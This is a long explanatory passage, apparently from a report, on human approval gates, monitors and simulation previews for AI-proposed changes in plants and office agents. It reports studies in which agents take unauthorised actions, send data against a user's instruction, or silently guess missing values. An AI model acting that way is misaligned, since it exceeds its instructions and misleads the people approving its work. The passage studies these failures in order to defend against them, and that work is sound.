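Even a perfect comparison shows only what changed. The conveyor program also ignored its overload signal. If an AI system repaired only the `NOT`, both the old and new versions would ignore the signal, so the tool wouldn't mark that fault. To catch a fault of omission, a reviewer has to compare the program with a description of what the machine is supposed to do, which a diff doesn't supply.

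### How much a reviewer can take in

Most evidence on diff size comes from software companies. The best-known figures date from 2006, when Smart Bear Software studied code reviews at Cisco, the network equipment maker. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers had carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines of production code. An article about the study on CM Crossroads, a site for software teams, advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, because reviewers found far fewer defects per line in longer changes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Smart Bear sold the review tool it was studying, and longer changes may have fewer defects per line to find, for instance because they include a lot of repetitive code.

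A controlled experiment avoids the second problem, since the researchers choose the code. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small and two larger changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, a later experiment on the same subject, reports that these participants performed significantly better on the small change. Those who could hold more in mind at once also found more "delocalized" defects, which a reader notices only by combining code from separate places. Such defects can easily arise in a control program, because one block may set a value that an interlock elsewhere relies on.

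The order of files in a long diff may also matter. Most reviewers start at the first file, and *First Come First Served* (2022) suggests that they may have used up their attention and working memory by the time they reach the last. A designer could reasonably put safety-related changes at the top even without a precise estimate of this effect.

The general advice to keep reviews small probably applies to ladder logic too, because a reader's working memory is limited whatever the programming language. But nobody knows how many rungs the 200-line figure corresponds to, so it shouldn't be taken as a limit for ladder logic. When an AI system renames switches across a hundred devices, as the Siemens agent can, the screen could collapse the renames that follow the stated rule into one line and show any other change in full, which would make exceptions the easiest to see.

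Splitting a large proposal into small ones creates its own risk, because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the whole tank is in service and the AI system makes two proposals. One lowers the chlorine setpoint to 0.8 mg/L, which gives 48 mg·min/L at the present flow. The other raises the flow from 250 to 420 m³ per hour, which gives about 43 mg·min/L at the present setpoint. Each change alone meets the works' requirement of 30, but together they give less than 29. If two approvers each saw only one of the proposals, both could correctly judge it safe by itself, and the works would still fail the requirement.

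### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested screens for this kind of problem with AI office assistants. The experiment is unusually useful here because it measured both rates that matter for a gate. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows. Sending it would break the user's instruction, and the user cannot tell this from the request.

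The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order.

The fourth screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, rearranged the facts shown on the third. It showed the user's instruction first, word for word, and then the exact action next to the file's history. One sentence above the buttons connected them, saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The participant could open the log entries behind that sentence. The screen didn't label the action as a violation, so the participant still had to judge whether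 it was one.

Each participant made 12 decisions, 6 on legitimate requests and 6 on malicious ones, for a total of 960. The fourth column below is the legitimate approval rate minus the unsafe approval rate.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap (percentage points) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 | 23.4 s |
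| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell at every step while legitimate approvals fell much less, so participants weren't just becoming more suspicious. Nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts, before the researchers rearranged anything. That supports a plant spending money on showing the tank volume before spending it on improving the screen's layout.

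The benefit of the rearrangement is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the ledger. They also answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), although that difference is uncertain too.

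The ledger did not help participants reject requests whose harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and the researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. Plant changes often involve such chains. For example, a setpoint affects a dose, the dose affects a concentration, and whether the concentration is sufficient depends on a tank not mentioned in the proposal.

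Half of the requests were malicious, which is far more than any plant would see. If the same rejection rates held where 10 proposals in 1,000 were wrong, approvers using the ledger would reject about 3 more wrong proposals than those using the short description, but also about 58 more sound ones, or roughly 19 for each additional wrong one. This drawback is smaller if the approver can hold a proposal and make a phone call, whereas the volunteers could only approve or deny.

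The volunteers weren't professional reviewers, and their tasks involved e-mail, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. The deciding fact in those tasks was always somewhere in the computer's records, but in a plant it may not be.

### An automatic monitor with a third answer

A monitoring program behind the ledger records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files came from which sources. Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately, without people. At 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's instruction, the monitor raised 107 correct alerts, missed 7 violations and returned "unknown" for 6. At 120 harmless points, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

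They then let the monitor block actions on its own, in trials with two small language models. The first model carried out an unauthorised action in 52 of 120 malicious runs (43.3%) without blocking and in 6 (5.0%) with it. For the second model, the number fell from 58 to 7. With blocking, each model also completed 4 fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. No human approver in the first experiment achieved a similar reduction, so checks that software can make reliably shouldn't be left to a person.

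The monitor depends heavily on complete records. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it caught 63.8% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%. Because it also blocked any action it couldn't assess, the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Plants rarely have complete records, so a monitor there would often return "unknown".

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a statement of what is missing. This may be the paper's most useful idea for a control room. On the chlorine screen, "Tank volume in service: no confirmation for 14 months" is better than a green tick or a refusal with no explanation, because it directs the approver to the one fact the software can't supply.

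### The AI system's reasons

The AI system can also explain its proposal in words. The screen should keep this explanation separate from the diff, because software can read the present value and the flow from the control system, while the AI system writes the explanation, which may be fluent but wrong. Whether such explanations help people refuse bad advice is disputed.

The discouraging evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study of 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. An AI system about as accurate as the workers recommended an answer and displayed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by an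 expert.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them, which is no real difference. When the AI system was wrong, explaining its answer lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by about 5% on the book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI system's mistakes there were easy to spot.

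Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, consciously or not, whether checking an AI's suggestion is worth the effort. Their 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

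On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size, although they described the same path. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

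These results are compatible. A person has to read a beer review to check a word highlighted in it, and reading the review is the whole task anyway. But they can check a path through a huge maze by following the line and looking for a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. An explanation seems to help when it makes checking the answer much less work than doing the task from scratch, and otherwise it mostly makes the answer more persuasive.

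For the chlorine proposal, a typical explanation might be that the present dose exceeds what disinfection requires, so a lower one would save chemicals. That is clear and reasonable, but an approver would have to redo the calculation to check it. "Assumes 500 m³ in service" is closer to the highlighted path in the maze experiment. But the maze participants could also see the walls. The equivalent here would be showing the positions of the tank's isolation valves next to the assumed volume, since the approver couldn't check the assumption without them. The experimenters also made sure that every wrong path visibly crossed a wall, but nothing guarantees that an error in a language model's explanation will be as easy to see.

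Listing assumptions has been tested fairly directly in one paper. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it often estimated one. It did this for six participants, and only three of them noticed.

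The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the size of that difference means little. However, several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, as the reasoning behind the chlorine proposal also does.

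For the third study, the researchers built a complete screen around the requirements and assumptions and compared it with the agent's ordinary display. With the new screen, participants took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 when they correctly identified a wrong answer. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or only two more correct decisions out of 48. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new screen, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The study had 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain.

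The new screen put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The same could easily happen in a plant, where "Contact time sufficient ✓" would make the AI system's claim look like a measurement. It seems safer to reserve ticks for facts confirmed by separate instruments or records, and to print the AI system's assumptions as plain text with their sources.

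### Tying the approval to the exact write

The screen should take the address, value and unit from the command that is waiting to run. Otherwise, the control system could write something different from what the approver saw, because a language model can make mistakes when it turns an instruction into a controller command. In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, researchers gave five models 50 test commands for setting four parameters on a Siemens controller, and the best models got 48 or 49 right. An approver who reads only the AI system's summary, "lower chlorine to 0.8", can't tell if the command is for the wrong tank.

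Some tools have no approval step for individual operations. *IndustriConnect* (2026) describes software adapters through which an AI assistant can operate industrial devices. A configuration switch turns write access on or off for a whole adapter. The paper acknowledges the gap and recommends human approval for safety-critical writes.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned assistant for a control room at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The operator would see the assistant's reason and a preview of the exact low-level operations, and would have to confirm them. The control software would then check the current state of the equipment and block the action if, for example, there was a conflicting alarm. The system is still a design, and its first version can only read data.

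*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for AI access to general business software, describes how to enforce the link using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data changes. Before the approval, the server can calculate one hash from the exact request and another from the recorded state of whatever the request would affect. Just before execution, it recalculates the state hash and executes the request only if the two state hashes match. The approval therefore applies only to that exact request, and only while the recorded state is unchanged.

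A plant can't copy this directly, because its measurements change constantly. If the hash included the flow, a drift from 250 to 251 m³ per hour would cancel the approval, and operators would soon be approving the same change repeatedly. Exact matching suits facts that are either true or false, such as the present setpoint, the controller's mode and the position of each isolation valve, but measurements need limits. By the earlier calculation, the new setpoint is safe up to 400 m³ per hour with the whole tank in service, so the approval could lapse above, say, 380 to allow for meter error.

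An approval that relies on a fact no instrument reports needs an expiry time. If the approver phones the maintenance supervisor at 14:10 and learns that the whole tank is in service, that answer might be valid for an hour, but it shouldn't authorise a write the next morning, because the stored figure will still be 500 m³ even if a crew has started work by then.

Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski describe in the journal *Applied Sciences* an industrial prototype they built with a cryptographic approval gate. An AI agent proposes a maintenance or scheduling action, and no machine moves without a person's documented authorisation. Approved actions then run through fixed routines whose limits the controller enforces. The researchers cite a survey of 117 people in industry, in which 47% of employees called human oversight irreplaceable.

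In tests by Graul and colleagues, the maintenance case took 14.9 seconds from start to finish, including 1.7 seconds of computing, and the scheduling case took 62 seconds, including about 15 of computing. So the person had roughly 13 seconds for the first decision and 47 for the second. Graul and colleagues stress that these were single scripted runs in a laboratory. The tests didn't measure how often a person would catch a wrong proposal. The cryptography can prove that somebody authorised an action, but not that they had seen the tank volume.

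## Can a predicted trend or a simulation expose a bad change?

A simulation preview tests a proposed change on a process model, a mathematical description of how the plant responds. The approval screen usually shows the result as a predicted trend, a curve of where a temperature, level or pressure will go after the change. A preview can expose a change that looks harmless as a number but does damage minutes or hours later. But the prediction can be wrong, and the approver cannot tell this from how smooth the curve looks.

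### Computing a preview

To compute a preview, software reads the current state of the plant, applies the proposed change to the process model, runs the model forward faster than real time, and compares the predicted values with the plant's limits. Some process models have thousands of equations. The simplest useful one has a single formula, which describes a first-order response with delay:

change = K × step × (1 − exp(−(t − delay) ÷ tau))

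The step is the size of the change to the setpoint, and t is the time since the write. K, the gain, is how far the measurement eventually moves for each unit of the step. The measurement doesn't move during the delay, so the formula applies only after it. Tau, the time constant, describes how quickly the measurement then moves. The measurement completes about 63% of its change in one tau and 95% in three.

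A hypothetical steam-heated vessel is at 80 °C and must stay below 95 °C. An AI system proposes raising the steam-flow setpoint by 5 units. The process model has a gain of 2 °C per unit, a delay of 2 minutes and a time constant (tau) of 10 minutes. The temperature should therefore rise by 2 × 5 = 10 °C, and the preview shows it levelling off at 90 °C.

Now suppose the true gain is 3.2. The steam meter might have started to read low, so that each unit on the screen represents 1.6 times as much steam as it did when engineers measured the gain. The vessel's temperature then rises toward 80 + 3.2 × 5 = 96 °C. An approver can't see this in the preview, because the software drew the curve with the old gain.

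The screen can at least show how large the model's error would have to be for the change to breach the limit. The limit is 15 °C above the present temperature and the step is 5 units, so the change is safe only if the gain is below 3 °C per unit. Few operators know a vessel's gain from memory. "Safe only if the temperature rises less than 1.5 times as far as predicted" would be easier to use, because the approver can compare it with how the temperature responded to the last few steam changes.

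A preview can also hide a bad change if it is too short. With a gain of 3.2, the vessel reaches only 91.6 °C in the first 15 minutes, so a 15-minute preview would look safe even if it used the correct gain. The curve should continue until the temperature has nearly settled, which takes about 45 minutes here, or the screen should show the final value.

### Checking the prediction after the write

Once the change is in the controller, the plant's response shows whether the preview was right. In the example, the temperatures would develop like this:

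| Minutes after the write | Predicted (gain 2) | Actual (gain 3.2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| 7 | 83.9 °C | 86.3 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 12 | 86.3 °C | 90.1 °C | 3.8 °C |
| 20 | 88.3 °C | 93.4 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 30 | 89.4 °C | 95.0 °C | 5.6 °C |
| Settled | 90.0 °C | 96.0 °C | 6.0 °C |

The vessel crosses its limit after about 30 minutes, but the gap is already 2.4 °C after 7 minutes. If the operator restores the old steam flow then, the temperature climbs for another 2 minutes because of the delay, peaks at about 88 °C and then falls. The operator has until just before minute 28 to restore the flow.

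An ordinary high-temperature alarm set at 93 °C would sound after about 19 minutes, whereas an alarm set at a 2 °C gap would sound after about 6. The gap alarm has to allow for normal variation, though. If the vessel's temperature often varies by 3 °C, a 2 °C threshold would produce constant false alarms, and operators would learn to ignore them. An alarm set at a 4 °C gap would still sound after about 13 minutes.

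An early gap between the predicted and measured temperatures shows that something is wrong, but it can have more than one cause. A reading of 86.3 °C at minute 7 could also come from a vessel with a gain of 2 and a tau of 5 minutes, which would heat up faster than predicted but still stop at 90 °C. That vessel would be at 88.6 °C at minute 12, whereas the real one is at 90.1 °C, already above the temperature where it should have settled. An operator who doesn't want to wait can restore the old flow at minute 7 and investigate, but this loses some heating if the vessel was only heating faster than predicted.

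Software should do this comparison, since the approver may have moved on to the next proposal. It needs to store the preview with the approval and compare the measurements with that preview until they settle. Plant staff also have to decide whether the software may restore the old setpoint automatically. Automatic restoration is sensible for the steam vessel but would be dangerous where the old setting had become unsafe, as the chlorine setpoint did when half the tank was isolated and the flow rose.

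A smaller first step makes the comparison safer. If the operator raises the steam flow by 2 units, the vessel settles at 86.4 °C instead of the predicted 84 °C. This reveals the true gain while the vessel is still more than 8 °C below its limit, and the approver can refuse the other 3 units.

### Three ways for a preview to be wrong

The process model is only one possible source of error. In each row of the next table, the preview shows 90 °C and the vessel ends up at 96 °C.

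| Error | Example | When a gap appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The true gain is 3.2 | After the 2-minute delay |
| Wrong starting state | Another operator raised the steam flow by 3 units two minutes ago, and the thermometer doesn't show it yet | Almost at once, before the new change can have any effect |
| Untested scenario | The flow of cold feed into the vessel drops overnight, which adds 6 °C | Not until that night |

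The preview software can account for the steam increase that hasn't shown up yet fairly easily, by recording recent changes and including their remaining effects. A starting state that no instrument measures is harder to account for. In the chlorine example, the analyser's readings would match a preview that wrongly assumed a full tank, so comparing the prediction with the outcome would never reveal the error.

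An untested scenario is the hardest error to see on the screen, because the prediction is correct for the conditions it simulates. With an accurate model and the correct starting state, the temperature follows the predicted curve exactly until the feed slows down. Somebody has to ask beforehand what would happen if the feed slowed.

Logic changes are especially prone to this problem. For example, the unused overload signal in the Antomatix conveyor program would show up only if somebody simulated an overloaded motor. A preview of a logic change should therefore list the scenarios that the software ran, because an approver can learn very little from "Passed 12 of 12 tests" alone. The plant should keep a standard set of scenarios that includes stuck valves, failed instruments and lost power.

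### A separate model for the preview

A preview that uses the AI system's own process model will repeat that model's errors, as the contact-time check did with the stored tank volume. Suppose 20 of the AI system's proposals would break a limit because the model's gain is wrong. A preview that uses the same model passes all 20. If the preview instead uses a separate model that engineers have fitted to the plant's own records, and that model has the same fault in only a tenth of these cases, it passes 2.

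A language model's own forecast is a poor substitute for a process model. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models control two small electric heaters. When a language model calculated the future temperature itself, its answer was 0.1 °C too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 °C too high after 30. The heat equations gave a rise of about half a degree between those times, but the language model predicted a rise of nearly 4. In some calculations it left out the heat lost to the surroundings, and in others it took one large step where it needed many small ones. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But a wrong forecast would look as fluent as a correct one on an approval screen, so the predicted trend should come from a simulator.

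A preview run in a second program is independent only if the two models also have different parameters, and preferably different sources of data. If engineers fitted both to records from before the steam meter drifted, both will have the old gain. Likewise, a preview of the chlorine change should take the tank volume from valve positions or maintenance records, not from the proposal.

When two models disagree, the screen should show both results. If one predicts 90 °C and the other 96 °C, showing only the average of 93 °C would look safe and hide the warning. An approver who sees both predictions still doesn't know which is right, but has a specific question to settle, such as how far the temperature rose after the last steam change.

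### Prototypes that simulate before acting

Several research prototypes use a simulation to check a language model's proposed changes before they reach a plant. Generally, the simulation runs a proposed change and other software compares the result with limits. If the change fails, the language model receives the reasons and tries again. No person approved any change in the tests described here, so the tests are evidence about the automatic checks that come before human approval.

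In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) apply the loop to plants with a fault. Their system proposes new setpoints or pump and valve commands and tests them on a process model with the same fault. Fixed rules then check that the simulated plant stays within its operating limits and recovers quickly enough, and that no valve or pump has to move faster than it can. If the language model reaches the retry limit, a pre-programmed fallback takes over.

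One of their two test plants was a simulated chemical reactor with controllers for temperature, level and inflow. They ran each of three faults ten times with each of two small language models, and counted a run as successful only if the language model found a passing change within five retries.

| Fault in the reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits that slow heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
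| Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries and always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini failed the run whenever its first proposal failed. Runs averaged roughly 45 to 50 seconds, which is acceptable for a vessel that responds over minutes.

The deposits led to a proposal that a person might well want to decide on. The cooling was close to its maximum and the temperature was still rising, so the language model lowered the inflow setpoint, which reduced both heat and production. The simulation could confirm that the reactor would be stable, but whether to accept the lost production is a business decision.

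On the second test plant, which filled and emptied a set of tanks, GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but it often added an unnecessary one. When the main pump was degraded, 71 of the model's 184 commands were unnecessary. Many runs failed as a result, and retrying fixed fewer than half of the runs that needed correction. An approver who reads such a list of commands should look for unnecessary commands as well as missing ones.

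These success rates show how often a language model found a change that passed the check, not how often the check approved an unsafe change. To measure that, the researchers would have needed proposals that passed on the process model and then failed in the plant. But the plant was itself a simulation, and the method depends on the assumption that the process model represents it well.

#### Tests with an inaccurate model

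Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an inaccurate simulation model in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*. Roll-to-roll machines pull a long sheet of flexible material over a series of rollers, and the wrong tension can wrinkle or damage it. The language model proposes changes to the control configuration in the form of new tuning parameters. A "safety filter" accepts a proposal only if the motor commands stay within limits, the simulated performance improves on the present tuning, and the worst-case error stays within a tolerance when the simulation model's parameters vary over a chosen range.

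The worst-case test allows for a wrong gain, but somebody has to choose the range of error it covers. For the steam vessel, a true gain 25% above the modelled one gives 92.5 °C, so a test with a range of 25% would pass the proposal. The test would catch the error only if the range extended beyond 50%.

The model that Li and colleagues used for the filter had a third less friction than the machine it represented. The controller they selected had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons on the model and 2.36 newtons when first deployed, about six times as much, although the two tests may have differed in detail. The system then compared the machine's behaviour with the simulation, proposed new tuning and put it through the filter. Two rounds of this cut the error by 55.7%, to 1.04 newtons. In another test, in which the line sped up tenfold, three rounds cut the error by 82.4%. In both tests,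 the retuned controller outperformed a conventional one.

A model that predicted the size of the error badly could therefore still help the system find better tuning. This is encouraging for proposals that only have to improve on the present setting. A hard limit such as 95 °C is more demanding, because the approver needs to know what temperature the process will reach. The "real" machine in the tests was also a simulation, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale machine, and the researchers leave hardware trials to future work. They don't report how many bad proposals the filter stopped.

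#### Stale data and missing faults

When Vyas and Mercangöz ran their heater experiment on real equipment, the language model took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action, and once took 73. The heaters kept running on the previous command during that time, so the temperatures no longer matched the starting temperatures in the language model's calculation. The mismatch led to more retries, which took more time. In the simulated version, the researchers could pause the heaters while the language model worked, and it took 12 seconds on average. The average error with GPT-3.5 was about 35% larger than with a conventional controller on the real heaters, and nearly three times as large in the simulation.

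An approver may take several minutes to decide, or longer if the decision needs a phone call. The software should therefore recompute the preview just before writing the change, and return the proposal to the approver if the new curve comes noticeably closer to a limit than the one they saw.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their process model can check proposals only against faults that somebody has already modelled. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia's 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, reports a similar dependence on precise digital descriptions of the plant and concludes that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions. A person may be able to recognise a fault missing from the model, but only if the screen shows which faults the model contains.

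#### The cost of trying again

Retries can help a lot when the check is reliable. In another test by Vyas and Mercangöz, language models had to find a permitted route from a fault state to normal operation on a map of plant states. The software that checked each route could not be wrong, because the map was a complete description of the plant in this test. On the largest maps, GPT-4o's first answer was valid 80% of the time, and with up to five retries it always found a valid route. A small Llama model improved only from 25% to 30%, since it tended to repeat routes that the software had already rejected.

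A process model can be wrong, so each retry gives a bad proposal another chance to pass a check that relies on the model. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of bad proposals, and the AI system makes five bad attempts in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The approver would see only the attempt that passed, with a predicted trend that looks safe. The approval screen should therefore show how many earlier versions failed and why.

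When no version passes, Vyas and Mercangöz's general design hands control to a cautious fallback or a human operator. In their heater test, however, when the system ran out of attempts, it applied the best action it had found. That does little harm with two small heaters, but at an approval gate, the software should reject the proposal or send it to the approver with the failed check clearly marked.

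### What operators do with predictions

Predictive displays are much older than language models. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, Warner's report for NASA, describes a technique in which a computer repeatedly runs a fast simulation and shows the result to the person at the controls. Warner noted that the prediction depends on "certain assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances". Scenarios outside those assumptions go untested.

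There is some evidence that predictive displays help operators. *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid* (Lau, Bernard and colleagues, 1988) reported that operators of the 5-megawatt research reactor at MIT benefited from predictions shown as computer graphics. Later studies of the idea for process plants include *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015).

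A faster response isn't necessarily a better decision. In an experiment with a simulated power station, people responded to faults sooner when the display showed how readings had changed over time, whether or not it also showed a prediction. In another experiment, people with alarm forecasts made diagnoses faster but no more accurately.

The most useful experiment for an approval gate would show people previews that are sometimes wrong and count how many bad changes they approve. There seems to be no such experiment with plant operators, but experiments with other decision aids give reason for caution. An approver might look at a predicted curve and the plant's history without noticing a gap between them, like the AutoCAMS students who looked at information without taking it in. An approver who sees the curve level off at 90 °C could also fail to question the steam meter, much as the medical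 students tested by Lyell and colleagues were reassured when a checking program gave no warning.

A preview could also help a sceptical approver by giving them a specific prediction to check against experience. If it shows that raising steam flow by 5 units will raise the temperature by 10 °C, an operator who remembers a 15 °C rise after the last 5-unit increase has a reason to object. The operator might not have made that connection from the instruction "raise steam flow by 5 units" alone.

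#### Several plans in a grid control room

Recommendations checked by simulation have reached at least one control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, a tool that helps the operators of a high-voltage power grid avoid overloaded lines during the next 24 hours. It searches for possible countermeasures and checks them with a load-flow calculation, which works out how power would divide among the lines.

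GridOptions gives the operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Some relieve the lines more, while others are simpler to carry out. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. Comparing options is meant to make them think harder than accepting or rejecting a single one would, so that they rely on the software neither too much nor too little. That is plausible, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't report how often operators notice a wrong prediction.

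Showing several plans doesn't protect against an error they all share. If every load-flow calculation uses the same wind forecast and the forecast is wrong, all the plans may look better than they are. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list a measure of uncertainty among the features that GridOptions still needs. They also suggest that operators should be able to enter their own plan and compare it with the software's, and that the tool could alert them when it recommends an action they haven't seen before. In a process plant, an operator could enter a plan to test a suspicion, for example by simulating the steam increase with a lower feed flow.

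### Drawing the uncertainty

A predicted temperature drawn as a single line ending at 90 °C looks more certain than it is. A band around the line can show the uncertainty, and the plant's own history is the best guide to the band's width. If the temperature rose by between 0.8 and 1.6 times the predicted amount after earlier steam changes, the band for the present proposal runs from 88 °C to 96 °C and crosses the limit. A label should state how often past results fell inside the band, because the approver might otherwise mistake its upper edge for the worst possible case.

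If the software stretches every curve to fill the graph window, a rise of 2 °C and a rise of 20 °C look alike. The graph should always show the limit and use the same scale from one proposal to the next.

But a band based on past errors covers only the kinds of error that have occurred and that the plant could measure. For the chlorine proposal, a narrow band around 0.8 mg/L would make the change look even safer than a single line does, so the screen should still list the assumptions next to the curve.

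When a prediction depends on whether something happens, the trend display needs a separate line for each outcome. For example, a simulation might predict that a vessel will settle at 96 °C if the feed slows tonight and at 90 °C if it doesn't. A single line halfway between would show 93 °C, which looks safe but is wrong in both cases. With two lines labelled "normal feed" and "slow feed", the approver knows to ask the next shift whether the feed is likely to slow. The software might run fifty such cases, which would be too many lines to read. It could draw only the expected and worst cases, name the condition that causes the worst one, and list the rest.

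The approver can also compare smaller changes under the same conditions, as the grid operators compare plans. The table shows the final temperature for three sizes of steam increase, assuming for simplicity that the effects are additive.

| Steam increase | As modelled | True gain 3.2 | Slow feed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 90.0 °C | 96.0 °C | 96.0 °C | 102.0 °C |
| 3 units | 86.0 °C | 89.6 °C | 92.0 °C | 95.6 °C |
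| 2 units | 84.0 °C | 86.4 °C | 90.0 °C | 92.4 °C |

An increase of 3 units exceeds the limit only if both things go wrong. An increase of 2 units stays below 95 °C in every column. A cautious approver can choose it without making up a compromise value, because the software has already tested it in the same cases as the original proposal.

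## When should the system ask, and what should a confirmation demand?

An approver who gets forty requests in a shift won't study the change diff and the predicted trend for every one. A plant therefore has to decide which changes are worth a person's attention, and what that person must do before the control system accepts the approval.

### What "Are you sure?" can catch

The simplest confirmation is a dialog with a question and two buttons. It gives people a second look after a slip, an action they didn't intend. An operator might type 1.8 instead of 0.8, or click "approve" on the wrong line of a list. The student in the formaldehyde experiment who pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window would probably have answered "no" to a dialog.

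A confirmation dialog doesn't correct a mistaken belief. An operator who mistakenly thinks the whole chlorine tank is in service will be sure that 0.8 mg/L is right and confirm it.

A false alarm in Hawaii shows both limits. On 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios about an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents preliminary findings from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. According to these findings, a supervisor started an unannounced drill at 8:05 by playing a recording to the officers who had just come on shift. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill".

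One officer reported hearing only that sentence. The officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that mixed live and test alerts. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes" at 8:07.

If the officer believed the missile threat was real, "yes" was an honest answer. Wiley cautioned that the FCC couldn't fully judge whether the officer believed it, because the officer had refused an interview and might have sent the live alert by accident while knowing it was a drill. The FCC's final report was firmer, stating that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

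The dialog would have been little use whether the officer had picked the wrong line or believed the missile was real. The software displayed the same question for test and live alerts and didn't show the message about to go out, so an officer who had picked the wrong line would have seen exactly the words they expected. "Send a LIVE missile warning to the whole state?" would have given that officer a reason to stop, but it would only have reassured an officer who believed the missile was real.

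The confirmation at the water works could read "Lower chlorine in Tank 2 from 1.2 to 0.8 mg/L until further notice?" This takes almost no effort and would catch an approval for the wrong tank, but not a proposal that doesn't account for the repair.

### How people learn to click through

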